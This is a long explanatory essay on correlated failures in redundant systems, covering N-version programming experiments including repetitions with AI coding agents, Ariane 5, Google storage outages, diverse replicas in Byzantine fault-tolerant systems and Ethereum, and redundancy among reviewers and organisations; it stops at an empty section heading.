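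Mixing methods still helps on average. Because 2θAθB can never exceed θA² + θB², the rate at which a mixed pair fails together is no higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. In practice, it is hard to find methods that make different inputs difficult. Using different programming languages may not be enough if the hard part is the geometry.

### The dispute over the 1986 result

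Knight and Leveson's strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped originate N-version programming, and his former students at UCLA. The two sides argued for years, and Knight and Leveson eventually quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis attributed the result to casual programming in a classroom, and thought a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Joseph, one of the former students, added that 200 random acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first, and that the 200 cases only confirmed that a program was fit for the experiment. They agreed that these procedures were inadequate for life-critical software. But the programs failed on only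 0.07% of cases on average, a lower average than any UCLA experiment had published.

The critics had also run their own experiment, in which six teams at UCLA wrote a flight-control program in six different languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counted faults, whereas voting depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs. They found no test of independence in the published papers. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms in detail across 64 pages, which they thought made the six programs nearly identical in design.

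Joseph also questioned what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system produces no wrong output. Knight and Leveson had counted this as a failure, and they defended that choice by arguing that a system that gives no answer has not done its job. The right view depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red when two programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight has to keep responding to its controls.

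Later evidence is mixed on whether better development produces independent failures. A NASA-led group that included Kelly, another of Avizienis's former students, tested twenty programs for an aerospace application in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the development method was close to UCLA's, but the failures were again not independent. Voting still lowered the average failure rate, which the reply gives as 0.6% for single programs and 0.02% for groups of three.

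The result most favourable to independence comes from Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). In 2002, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong each wrote a program for the same application as in the NASA experiment, working from a corrected specification. Each program passed about 1,200 acceptance tests and then ran on 100,000 random cases. Thirty programs never failed. The other four produced 57 joint failures, each involving two programs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 63.

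Individual pairs did not match the prediction as closely as that total did. One pair failed together 25 times, when independence predicts about eight. Another pair never failed together, although independence predicts about 17 times. With so few failing programs, the near match in the total may be a coincidence.

Cai and colleagues also overstate the benefit. They estimate that three programs are about 15,000 times as reliable as one, but they divide the 57 joint failures by the number of possible triples, as if each pair of programs belonged to only one triple. Each pair belongs to 32 triples, and counting them all reduces the gain to about 450 times, which is still much larger than in the other experiments.

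Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability estimates based on independence could be too optimistic, and they limited that conclusion to the one problem they had tested. They never claimed that N-version programming was useless, and neither side's evidence shows that it is.

### AI agents write the same program

N-version programming remained rare partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. AI coding agents, which can write a program, run it and correct their own errors, make extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used such agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification.

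They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three languages, Python, Rust and Pascal, to get 69 configurations. Each configuration produced at most one program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 cases to enter the main test, and 48 did. Of the other 21 configurations, 12 failed to deliver the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

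On a million random test cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. The z-statistic of 29.20 again decisively rejects independence.

Nearly all these joint failures came from calculating the wrong circle. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, yet a circle of radius 5 contains them.

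Changing the language or the agent did not prevent this error. Among the programs that failed, there were 121 pairs in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agent systems. Those counts imply that sixteen programs, eight in Rust and four each in Python and Pascal, failed on the same 419 inputs. Two more failed on those 419 and on others.

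A smaller group of failures resembles the cosine mistake of 1986. Programs from one of Google's Gemini models measured an angle in the opposite direction from the reference program. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but not when the program compares numbers with limited precision. Ron and colleagues attribute these failures to an ambiguity in the specification.

They then tested every possible group of three programs, counting a group as failing a case when at least two of its members failed it. Single programs failed on an average of 387.44 cases in a million, and groups of three on 130.99. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The worst group failed on 419 cases, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

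Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is an improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to about 0.5 failures in a million (three times the square of the average failure rate). The observed average is nearly 300 times higher.

The circle mistake explains almost all of the difference. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on those 419 inputs, and 31% of all groups of three contain at least two of the eighteen. Multiplying 419 by 31% gives about 131, which is nearly the whole average for groups of three. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a few hundred inputs were very hard for the programs and almost all the others were easy.

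Much of the improvement also depends on the one very bad program, whose other failures the vote could correct. Without that program, single programs would average about 173 failures in a million and groups of three about 123, so voting would reduce failures by less than a third. Voting is still useful as protection against an unusually bad program, since nobody knows in advance which program that will be.

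The experiment covers a single specification, and each configuration produced only one program, so another run could give different numbers. The models may also have learned the same wrong shortcut from similar training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible influence. Other researchers have directly measured whether models share errors when they answer questions rather than write programs.

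### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about thirty more tests, many designed to probe extreme inputs.

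For each pair of solutions to the same problem, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each solution's failures were spread randomly over the tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on extreme inputs 72% did.

Part of this excess overlap arises because the comparison treats all tests as equally hard when some are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this effect by separating ordinary from extreme inputs, but they cannot remove it. Overlap of this kind still matters for a voting system, because a hard input can defeat the majority even if the solutions have nothing else in common.

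The researchers counted a system as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Single solutions achieved this 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the solutions, they also calculated how much the groups would have improved if failures were independent. The actual improvement was 43% of that amount for groups of three and 44% for groups of five, so increasing the group from three solutions to five barely helped.

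| What the three solutions had in common | Share of the independent gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and asking the same model for an unconventional solution helped little. In groups of three, the pair of models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59% of the gain that independent failures would give. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded 98% of the time on its own and 97% of the time in its best combination with another model.

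Programs that fail in different ways can share the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 solutions failed in 16 different ways, but most had the same error. Those relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of examining where the values were.

The study left out the largest models available at the time, and contest problems are shorter and clearer than most real specifications. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this clarity should favour independence, because it leaves less ambiguity for the models to misread in the same way. The failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

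### Four replicas with different programs

The counts from the 1986 experiment and its repetition also show how running different programs would affect a Byzantine fault-tolerant system. Suppose each of four PBFT replicas runs a different program, chosen at random from one of the two collections. If a wrong answer counts as a fault, as in Schneider's definition, the system exceeds its limit of one fault on any input that two or more of the four programs get wrong.

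| Failures per million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| At least two of three fail | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| At least two of four fail | 69 | 203 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 3.0 | 0.9 |

(The figures for independent failures assume that every program has the average failure rate.)

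Four different student programs would exceed the limit about a tenth as often as four copies of one program, but still 23 times as often as independence predicts. Using four different AI-written programs instead of four copies of one would only halve the rate, leaving it more than 200 times what independence predicts.

The AI-written programs fail less often individually than the student programs, but a group of them is less reliable. Most joint failures among the student programs involved four or fewer of the 27, while one mistake affected 18 of the 48 AI-written programs. A designer who compared only individual failure rates would choose the wrong collection for the four replicas.

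## What have correlated failures done to running systems, and how do engineers respond?

Engineers often back up a critical unit with an identical one. The spare protects against a broken part but not against a design mistake, because the spare contains the same mistake. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way on its first flight.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movements. The main computer used data from one unit and would switch to the other, which was already running, if the first failed. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

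The fault lay in a routine that aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, but Ariane 5 didn't need it. The program converted a variable that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in those 40 seconds to reach the limit, but Ariane 5 gained speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded it.

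The conversion failed in the backup unit 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, and the unit shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, with no backup left to switch to. The active unit sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, turning the rocket so suddenly that it broke apart.

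Neither unit had broken. Any number of additional identical units would have shut down at almost the same moment, so no voting protocol could have saved the flight. The active unit's failure was also not a clean crash, because it passed on data that the main computer wrongly treated as measurements. Schneider's fail-stop processor halts before any error can reach other processors.

The specification required the units to shut down after any such error. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced this rule to a culture of considering only random hardware failures. If errors come only from broken hardware, it makes sense to turn off the unit with the error and use the other. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed that physical limits or wide safety margins would keep the other three small enough.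 Nobody tested the units on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which the Board thought would have exposed the fault.

The Board recommended such tests for future flights. It also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down, and it wanted engineers to consider software when they list the single faults that could destroy a mission. The Board believed engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

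### A year of failures in Google's data centres

Engineers need records from many machines over a long period to measure how common correlated failures are. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010), Ford, Labelle and colleagues studied a year of failures in Google's main storage system, which consisted of tens of "cells", each with 1,000 to 7,000 nodes, usually in one building. They counted a node as unavailable when it stopped answering health checks, and focused on outages of at least 15 minutes.

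"Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems" groups failures into bursts, in which each node failed within two minutes of the one before. About 37% of failures belonged to a burst of two or more nodes. The paper estimates that an unrelated failure had an 8% chance of falling into such a burst by coincidence, and a 0.068% chance of falling into a burst of ten or more. Some bursts were sudden, as when a data centre lost power. In others, nodes went down at regular intervals because operators were restarting or upgrading them in turn.

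Large bursts of failures tended to hit nodes in the same rack. Of the bursts that affected at least ten nodes, only 3% had every node in a different rack. Racks share power and network equipment, but Ford and colleagues warn that this equipment isn't always the cause. A bad batch of components or a new version of the storage software can produce a similar pattern if engineers install it roughly rack by rack.

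To see how the bursts affected stored data, they built a model from the recorded failures and calculated how long a piece of data would stay available on average. They then repeated the calculation for independent failures at the same total rate. The table converts their results from days to years.

| Full copies of the data | With the observed bursts | If failures were independent | Overestimate |
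|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years | 3.4 times |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years | 200 times |
| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years | 20,000 times |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years | 3.7 million times |

These periods look so long because each is for a single piece of data, and a cell holds millions. If a cell stored three copies of each of a million pieces, one piece would become unavailable every week on average, whereas the independence model predicts one every 3.7 years.

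Google also used codes that add correction blocks to the data, so that any large enough subset of the blocks can restore the rest. One such code spreads the data over twelve nodes and survives the loss of any four. Assuming independent failures overstated its average time to failure by a factor of about 350 million. For a code with thirteen blocks, the same table implies an overestimate by a factor of nearly four billion.

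Extra copies still helped more than they would if common-cause failures set a fixed minimum on the failure rate. In Google's data, a fourth copy made stored data last about 20 times longer, compared with 2,000 times if failures were independent. Extra copies probably helped this much because most bursts hit only part of a cell. The bursts that caused most of the damage affected between 1% and 10% of a cell. If a burst takes out 5% of the nodes at random, an extra copy has a 95% chance of escaping it, so bursts cut off access to the data only a twentieth as often.

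The usual Markov models of storage can't capture such bursts, so Ford and colleagues used one in which a single event could affect several blocks at once. It treated node failures within an event as correlated, but still assumed that the events were independent of one another. For one cell, the model predicted an average of 5 million days before a piece of data became unavailable, while the observed average was 1.76 million. They considered that close enough for comparing designs, but not for predicting the reliability of a particular design.

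### Where to put the copies

In the same model, cutting the time to restore lost blocks by 10% would reduce unavailability by 19% for one of Google's erasure codes if failures were independent. With the observed bursts of failures, cutting it by 90% reduced unavailability by only 6%. Fast repair protects data against a second failure that comes later, but a burst can make too many blocks unavailable before any repair begins.

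Where the data was stored mattered more. For schemes that used many blocks, placing the blocks in different racks typically tripled the time to failure from small and medium bursts. Four copies split between two data centres lasted 77 times as long as four copies in one, even if restoring data from the other centre took a day.

To get the figure for two data centres, Ford and colleagues make a new assumption that failures at different centres are independent, because the centres share no power plant or network link. That may be reasonable for power and networks, but it leaves out a faulty program that engineers install in both centres. The measurements also describe Google's machines before 2010. Ford and colleagues say that failure patterns vary dramatically with hardware, workload and operating practice, so other fleets will have different figures. The study covers only nodes that stopped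 responding, so it doesn't measure how often several nodes give the same wrong answer.

### A spare with different software

The Space Shuttle had some protection against a bug in its main program. Besides the four identically programmed computers, it carried a fifth with flight software that another contractor had written separately. The fifth computer didn't vote with the others, but the crew could hand control to it if the main program failed.

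This arrangement doesn't require comparing the outputs of different programs. But it depends on a person noticing that the main program has failed, which nobody can do in a service that handles thousands of requests a second. A Byzantine fault-tolerant group can outvote a faulty program automatically if the correct programs produce answers the group can compare.

### How BASE makes different programs comparable

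Correct programs often give different answers to the same request. A file server, for instance, gives each file a "handle", an identifier that the client uses in later requests. The standard for network file servers lets each server choose its handles arbitrarily. If four replicas run different file servers, a client that opens a file may receive four different handles. All four are correct, but a PBFT client needs two matching replies, so it accepts none of them.

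*BASE* (Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, 2001) solved this problem for existing software. It first defines a common specification, which is deterministic and describes only what clients can see. Each replica then runs its own file server inside a wrapper, code that translates between the server and the common specification. The wrapper replaces the server's file handle with an identifier that is the same on every replica, and keeps a table for converting it back. The leader proposes a time, as in PBFT, where the servers would otherwise read different clocks.

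A damaged replica also needs a way to copy its data from the others, which may store it in different formats. BASE therefore includes one function that converts each server's files into a common form and another that converts them back. This can also remove errors, because a repaired replica rebuilds its own files from the common form instead of copying another server's internal data.

Rodrigues and colleagues call their approach "opportunistic" N-version programming. A designer uses existing competing products instead of paying several teams to write the same program. The researchers expected this to work for databases, web servers, file systems and operating systems, each of which had at least four separately maintained versions.

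In one test, a file service with four replicas running Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and FreeBSD took 1,662 seconds to complete a benchmark that imitates software development. An ordinary server running OpenBSD, the slowest of the four systems, took 1,599 seconds on its own, and one running Linux, the fastest, took 338. The replicated service was therefore 4% slower than the OpenBSD server and 391% slower than the Linux server. With Linux on all four replicas, the overhead was only 26%.

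Linux was faster partly because it confirmed changes before storing them safely, which the standard forbids. Three of the four replicas are enough for a quorum, so the group didn't have to wait for OpenBSD, but OpenBSD kept falling behind and copying data from the others, which slowed them down. When the replicas restarted in turn as a precaution, each had to serve as leader for a while, and the service was 22% slower than OpenBSD alone.

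The wrapper and conversion functions took only 1,105 statements of new code, compared with 17,735 in the parts of the Linux kernel that handled the same files and disks. To save work, Rodrigues and colleagues used the same wrapper on all four operating systems. A bug in the wrapper would affect every replica, which is a reason to keep this code small.

Wrapping is harder when two products behave very differently, because the wrapper may have to implement most of the functionality itself, and a complicated wrapper is likely to introduce its own bugs. Some products also don't let outside code read all the data the wrapper needs. Rodrigues and colleagues had this problem with a database called Thor, whose four replicas all ran the same program, and could work around it only because they had the source code.

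### How many flaws do operating systems share?

Rodrigues and colleagues measured speed and the amount of new code, but not whether the different systems failed separately. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) examined this for security flaws, using the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each flaw affects. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) extended the study to 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011 in eleven operating systems.

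If four replicas share no flaws, an attacker needs to find a different flaw for each replica they want to control. While they look for the second, engineers may find and fix the first.

The number of shared flaws varied widely between pairs. The last column of the table counts only flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network. It leaves out flaws in optional applications, which a secure server wouldn't have.

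| Pair of operating systems | All shared flaws | Shared flaws on a secure server |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 40 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Red Hat | 11 | 4 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2008 | 1 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 0 | 0 |

A new release of the same product offers little diversity. Of the 334 flaws reported in Windows 2008, 84% also affected Windows 2003. Unrelated operating systems shared far fewer flaws. On secure servers, 18 of the 55 possible pairs shared none, according to the study's table, although its text gives 21.

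In a group of four replicas that tolerates one fault, a flaw shared by any two is enough to exceed that limit. The published counts show that no four of the eleven operating systems were free of shared flaws. Several groups came close, including OpenBSD, OpenSolaris, Ubuntu and Windows 2008, which had only one shared flaw. Four copies of OpenBSD would have shared 62 flaws, and four copies of Windows 2003 would have shared 138.

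OpenSolaris and Ubuntu look good partly because they had few reported flaws overall. Only six OpenSolaris flaws and ten Ubuntu flaws were relevant to a secure server, so few could be shared with other systems. Garcia and colleagues say in their first study that their results are not "definite evidence", because the database records flaws, not intrusions. They also assume that one attack works on every system with the same flaw, which may be too pessimistic, since an attacker may have to adapt the attack to each system.

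Four systems chosen from past records may still develop shared flaws. In *DIVERSYS*, Garcia, Neves and Bessani (2012) proposed deploying different operating systems so that a single exploit would not compromise the whole group. Their Lazarus system, presented in 2019, automates the choice of operating systems. It tracks newly published flaws and replaces replicas when the current combination becomes too risky. Lazarus can respond only to reported flaws, so an attacker who is the first to find a shared one still has an advantage.

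### Making variants of one program

Engineers can also generate different versions of a single program automatically. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014) combined a Byzantine protocol with a compiler that produces diverse versions, and restored the replicas periodically. Roeder and Schneider had earlier proposed restarting each replica with a newly randomised version, in which data and instructions sit in different places in memory. Many attacks depend on knowing those places, so an attack written for one version is likely to crash another instead of taking control of it.

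Garcia and colleagues point out that Roeder and Schneider's transformations preserve what the program does. The variants all give the same answers, which makes them easy to compare, but they also share any error in the program's logic. If engineers had applied these transformations to Ariane's two units, both would still have failed when converting the same large number to 16 bits.

*PatchyBFT* (2026) proposes using large language models to diversify fault-tolerant systems automatically. Models can change how a program works as well as its layout, so they could in principle remove a logical error from some of the versions. But the AI-written programs in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment often contained the same mistake, even when different models had written them. Automatically generated versions are therefore useful only if somebody checks how often they fail on the same inputs.

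### Ethereum and the share of each client

Validators on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, routinely use different programs, called clients, to do the same job. Several teams write these clients from a common public specification. Validators vote in proportion to their stake, as in Tendermint. A block becomes final, meaning users can treat it as permanent, once votes carrying two-thirds of the total stake support it. Each validator chooses its own clients, so the validators running a popular client can together hold a large share of the stake.

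The effect of a bug depends on this share and on what the bug does. A bug may cause a client to stop voting, or to accept an invalid block and vote for the chain that contains it.

| Stake using the faulty client | If the client stops voting | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | The other 75% finalise the correct chain | The other 75% finalise the correct chain |
| 40% | Nothing becomes final | Nothing becomes final |
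| 70% | Nothing becomes final | The wrong chain becomes final |

If validators with more than one-third of the stake run a faulty client, those with healthy clients no longer have the two-thirds they need to finalise the chain. If the faulty client's share exceeds two-thirds, the validators running it can finalise a chain on their own. These are the limits of Byzantine agreement applied to stake, and they hold even when every validator is honest and nobody is attacking the network.

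A pause in finality is much easier to recover from than a wrong chain that has become final. During a pause, validators can repair or replace the faulty client, and if they take too long, the protocol gradually reduces the deposits of those who aren't voting until the rest hold two-thirds of the stake. If a wrong chain becomes final, the validators that voted for it can't simply switch to the correct one, because the protocol penalises contradictory votes. The penalty also grows with the total stake of the validators that break the rules at around the same time. A mistake that many validators make together therefore costs each of them more than it would cost one validator alone, which is a reason to avoid the most popular client.

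To keep any single bug from stopping finality, each client must run on less than a third of the stake, which takes at least four clients. This is the same condition as for fail-prone sets, with the validators that use each client forming one set. Each validator also needs two kinds of client, one to execute transactions and another to agree on blocks, and a bug in either can stop it from voting correctly. Four well-balanced clients of one kind won't help if most validators use the same client of the other kind.

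### What diversity costs

If every validator ran the same client, they would all accept or reject the same blocks, even when the client was wrong. With several clients, an ambiguity in the specification can split the network even if each team interpreted it reasonably. The conflicting angle measurements in Ron and colleagues' experiment arose in a similar way. A voting system can't distinguish such a disagreement from a fault, so correct programs that disagree count toward the number of faults it can tolerate. But the disagreement at least shows that something may be wrong, whereas four identical programs with the same bug would all give the same wrong result.

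Running more programs also takes more work, because each has its own flaws to repair and administrators have to know all of them well enough to keep them secure. BASE also reduces speed, since the group periodically has to run at the pace of its slowest member.

Different programs can also share a mistake because they implement the same standard. The flaw that affected the most systems in Garcia and colleagues' study was in the handling of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. It let an attacker disrupt network service on three versions of Windows and three BSD systems, and it was the only flaw shared within the group of OpenBSD, OpenSolaris, Ubuntu and Windows 2008. Garcia and colleagues suggest that reused code often causes such flaws. Another flaw, which let attackers send users to false internet addresses, affected three Linux systems and two versions of Windows. Garcia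 and colleagues attribute it to BIND, a widely used program for looking up addresses, but Windows has its own program for this, so the weakness was probably in what the protocol allowed both programs to do.

Separately written software might not have saved Ariane 5 either. The specification left out the new rocket's trajectory, so a second team would have had no more reason than the first to expect a value large enough to overflow the variable, though it might still have protected the variable or stored it in a larger format. The specification also required the unit to shut down after any error of this kind, so if the second program had run into an error of its own, it would have shut down too.

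## Does redundancy make organisations of fallible people reliable?

Organisations duplicate people as well as machines. For example, a second engineer checks a design, or two agencies run services along the same route. The political scientists who began to defend such duplication in the late 1960s took their reasoning from engineering. Part of the mathematics comes from lectures that John von Neumann gave in January 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

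### Von Neumann's majority votes

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could be reliable when every part sometimes malfunctions. His parts, which he called organs, are idealised relays or nerve cells, and each gives the wrong output with probability ε every time it operates. One of them, the majority organ, has three inputs and outputs the signal that at least two of them carry. It malfunctions as often as any other organ, so no part of the machine can be trusted to take the vote without error.

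Suppose that the three inputs should all carry the same signal, and that each is wrong with probability η. Von Neumann gives two upper limits for the probability that the output is wrong:

- ε + 3η, whatever the relation between the inputs' errors
- ε + 3η², if those errors are independent

Without independence, the upper limit on the vote's error rate is always larger than η, the limit for each input, so errors may build up from one stage to the next. Correlated errors can make a vote worse than no vote. If three inputs are each wrong 10% of the time, and the errors always occur two at a time, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the errors are independent.

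If failures are independent, repeated voting lowers the error rate. Suppose that each organ has a failure rate, ε, of 1 in 1,000 operations, that the inputs are wrong 10% of the time, and that each round of voting takes the majority of three outputs, each from a separate copy of the previous round. The error rate falls to about 2.9% after one round, 0.35% after two and 0.10% after three. It can't fall below ε, because the last organ may fail. Voting helps only if ε is less than one-sixth. Above that, each vote adds more errors than it removes, and the error rate approaches 50%.

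Triplicating every stage of a calculation 160 steps deep would require about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, a number von Neumann put somewhat above that of the electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing in 0.5% of its operations, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Increasing the bundles to 17,500 lines would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

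These results assume that each malfunction is independent of every other and of the state of the machine. Von Neumann chose this assumption because it was simple, and called the assumption that malfunctions depend on one another "a good deal more realistic". He also warned that in a machine with feedback, an error could return to the part that produced it, so that the machine stored its errors and repeated them. To prevent this, he shuffled the lines within each bundle.

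How reliable the large bundles are depends heavily on whether failures are independent. The eight-hour target allows about seven errors in 100 trillion operations. If a shared cause disabled a whole bundle once in a billion operations, the error rate would be about 14,000 times the target with either size of bundle.

### Landau's case for duplication

The idea reached public administration through Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, who published *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* in 1969. Most writers on administration then regarded duplication as waste. Landau begins with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft, and explained afterwards that all planes have such safety factors. In Landau's view, an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is very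 redundant. Overlap rather than duplication saved this one, because other controls could do part of the rudder's work.

Landau also thought that redundancy exposes mistakes. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argues that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect an error. Two people who do the same calculation may at least find that they disagree. He calls it a false economy when managers commit early to one solution to save money or keep control, because they are acting as if they knew the answer.

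Jonathan Bendor, who worked on the same research project as Landau at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the arithmetic with car brakes. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his example, in which each brake circuit has a one in ten chance of failing. If the circuits are independent, two both fail one time in 100 (1/10²), and three all fail one time in 1,000 (1/10³). In general, n independent units that each fail with probability p all fail with probability pⁿ.

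Duplication is as effective as the formula implies only if one working circuit is enough to stop the car, the circuits fail independently, and adding another circuit doesn't make the existing ones less reliable. The last condition is safe to assume for brakes but not for people.

### Buses, trains and rival plans

Bendor examined three American transport systems in the fourth volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980) and developed his argument in the book *Parallel Systems* (1985). He expected separate services covering the same area to keep people moving when one of them broke down, and rival planners to search harder for good designs.

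In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rapid rail district served overlapping territory. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical problems and labour disputes affected the trains. The two organisations were almost completely independent, so a failure in one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone.

Washington, D.C. had put its buses and trains under one authority. The system was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But its managers concentrated on finishing the railway and neglected the old bus fleet for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, though cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the railway saved several million dollars a year.

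In Minneapolis–St Paul, two regional agencies proposed competing designs for a transit system. Their rivalry drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to consider them. No participant had the final design in mind at the start. The contest also became too personal, and Bendor suggested rules of due process to prevent this.

The Bay Area is good evidence that independent services can cover for each other. Comparing it with Washington cannot show how much redundancy helps, because the two differed in equipment as well as organisation, and Washington did well without redundancy. In Minneapolis, the benefit came from the differences between the two agencies' plans, not from either agency serving as a spare for the other.

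The Bay Area's redundancy had a harder test in 1989, when an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*, motorists could take other bridges, and many commuters switched to the railway tunnel under the bay, which had huge unused capacity. The earthquake was a shared cause that might have closed every crossing, but it didn't. The tunnel's spare capacity mattered as much as its survival, because trains that were already full could not have carried the extra commuters.

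Keeping services separate can also make each of them worse. *The economist and the “redundancy” fallacy* (Human Transit, 2012) describes what happened after Britain privatised its buses and treated cooperation between companies as collusion. Passengers with one company's ticket had to let the other company's bus go by. If two companies each run a bus every 20 minutes, evenly spaced, a passenger whose ticket is good for both waits at most ten minutes, but a passenger with a ticket for only one may wait for 20. The article concludes that true redundancy works only where demand is very dense.

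### Two reviewers and two kinds of mistake

A brake circuit can fail to stop the car, but it can also jam and stop the car when it shouldn't. Adding circuits makes total brake failure less likely and jamming more likely. Decisions have the same problem, and Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover it. He applied the result to NASA's behaviour before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. NASA can launch when it is unsafe to do so, or it can hold back a launch that would have been safe. (Statisticians call the two kinds of mistake type I and type II errors.)

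Reviewers can work in series or in parallel, terms that come from electrical circuits. In series, a launch needs every reviewer's approval, while in parallel one approval is enough.

Suppose two reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether or not the launch is safe, and their errors are independent. In series, where both must approve, an unsafe launch goes ahead only if both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But a safe launch needs both to be right, so they block 19% of safe launches (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In parallel, where one approval is enough, 19% of unsafe launches go ahead and 1% of safe ones are blocked.

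Now suppose that the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained together or read the same report. Both are then wrong 5.5% of the time (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) instead of 1%, so reviewers in series let through more than five times as many unsafe launches. They also block fewer safe launches, 14.5% instead of 19%, because their errors overlap more.

With three reviewers, pairwise correlation alone no longer determines the result. The figures in the table are for reviewers who share a single judgement on half of all launches and decide independently on the rest, which also gives each pair a correlation of 0.5.

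| Rule | Unsafe launches approved, independent errors | Safe launches blocked, independent errors | Unsafe launches approved, correlated errors | Safe launches blocked, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, both must approve | 1% | 19% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, one approval is enough | 19% | 1% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Three, all must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
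| Three, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Adding a third reviewer in series cuts unsafe approvals tenfold if errors are independent, but only from 5.5% to 5.1% if they are correlated. In the correlated case, the third reviewer still blocks another 4% of safe launches. The majority rule is the only one in the table that reduces both kinds of mistake, and correlation removes about half of that improvement.

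Byzantine protocols involve a similar choice, since adding a fifth PBFT replica makes conflicting decisions less likely but stoppages more likely. An organisation has to decide which mistake is worse before it can tell whether another reviewer would help.

### When the spare causes the accident

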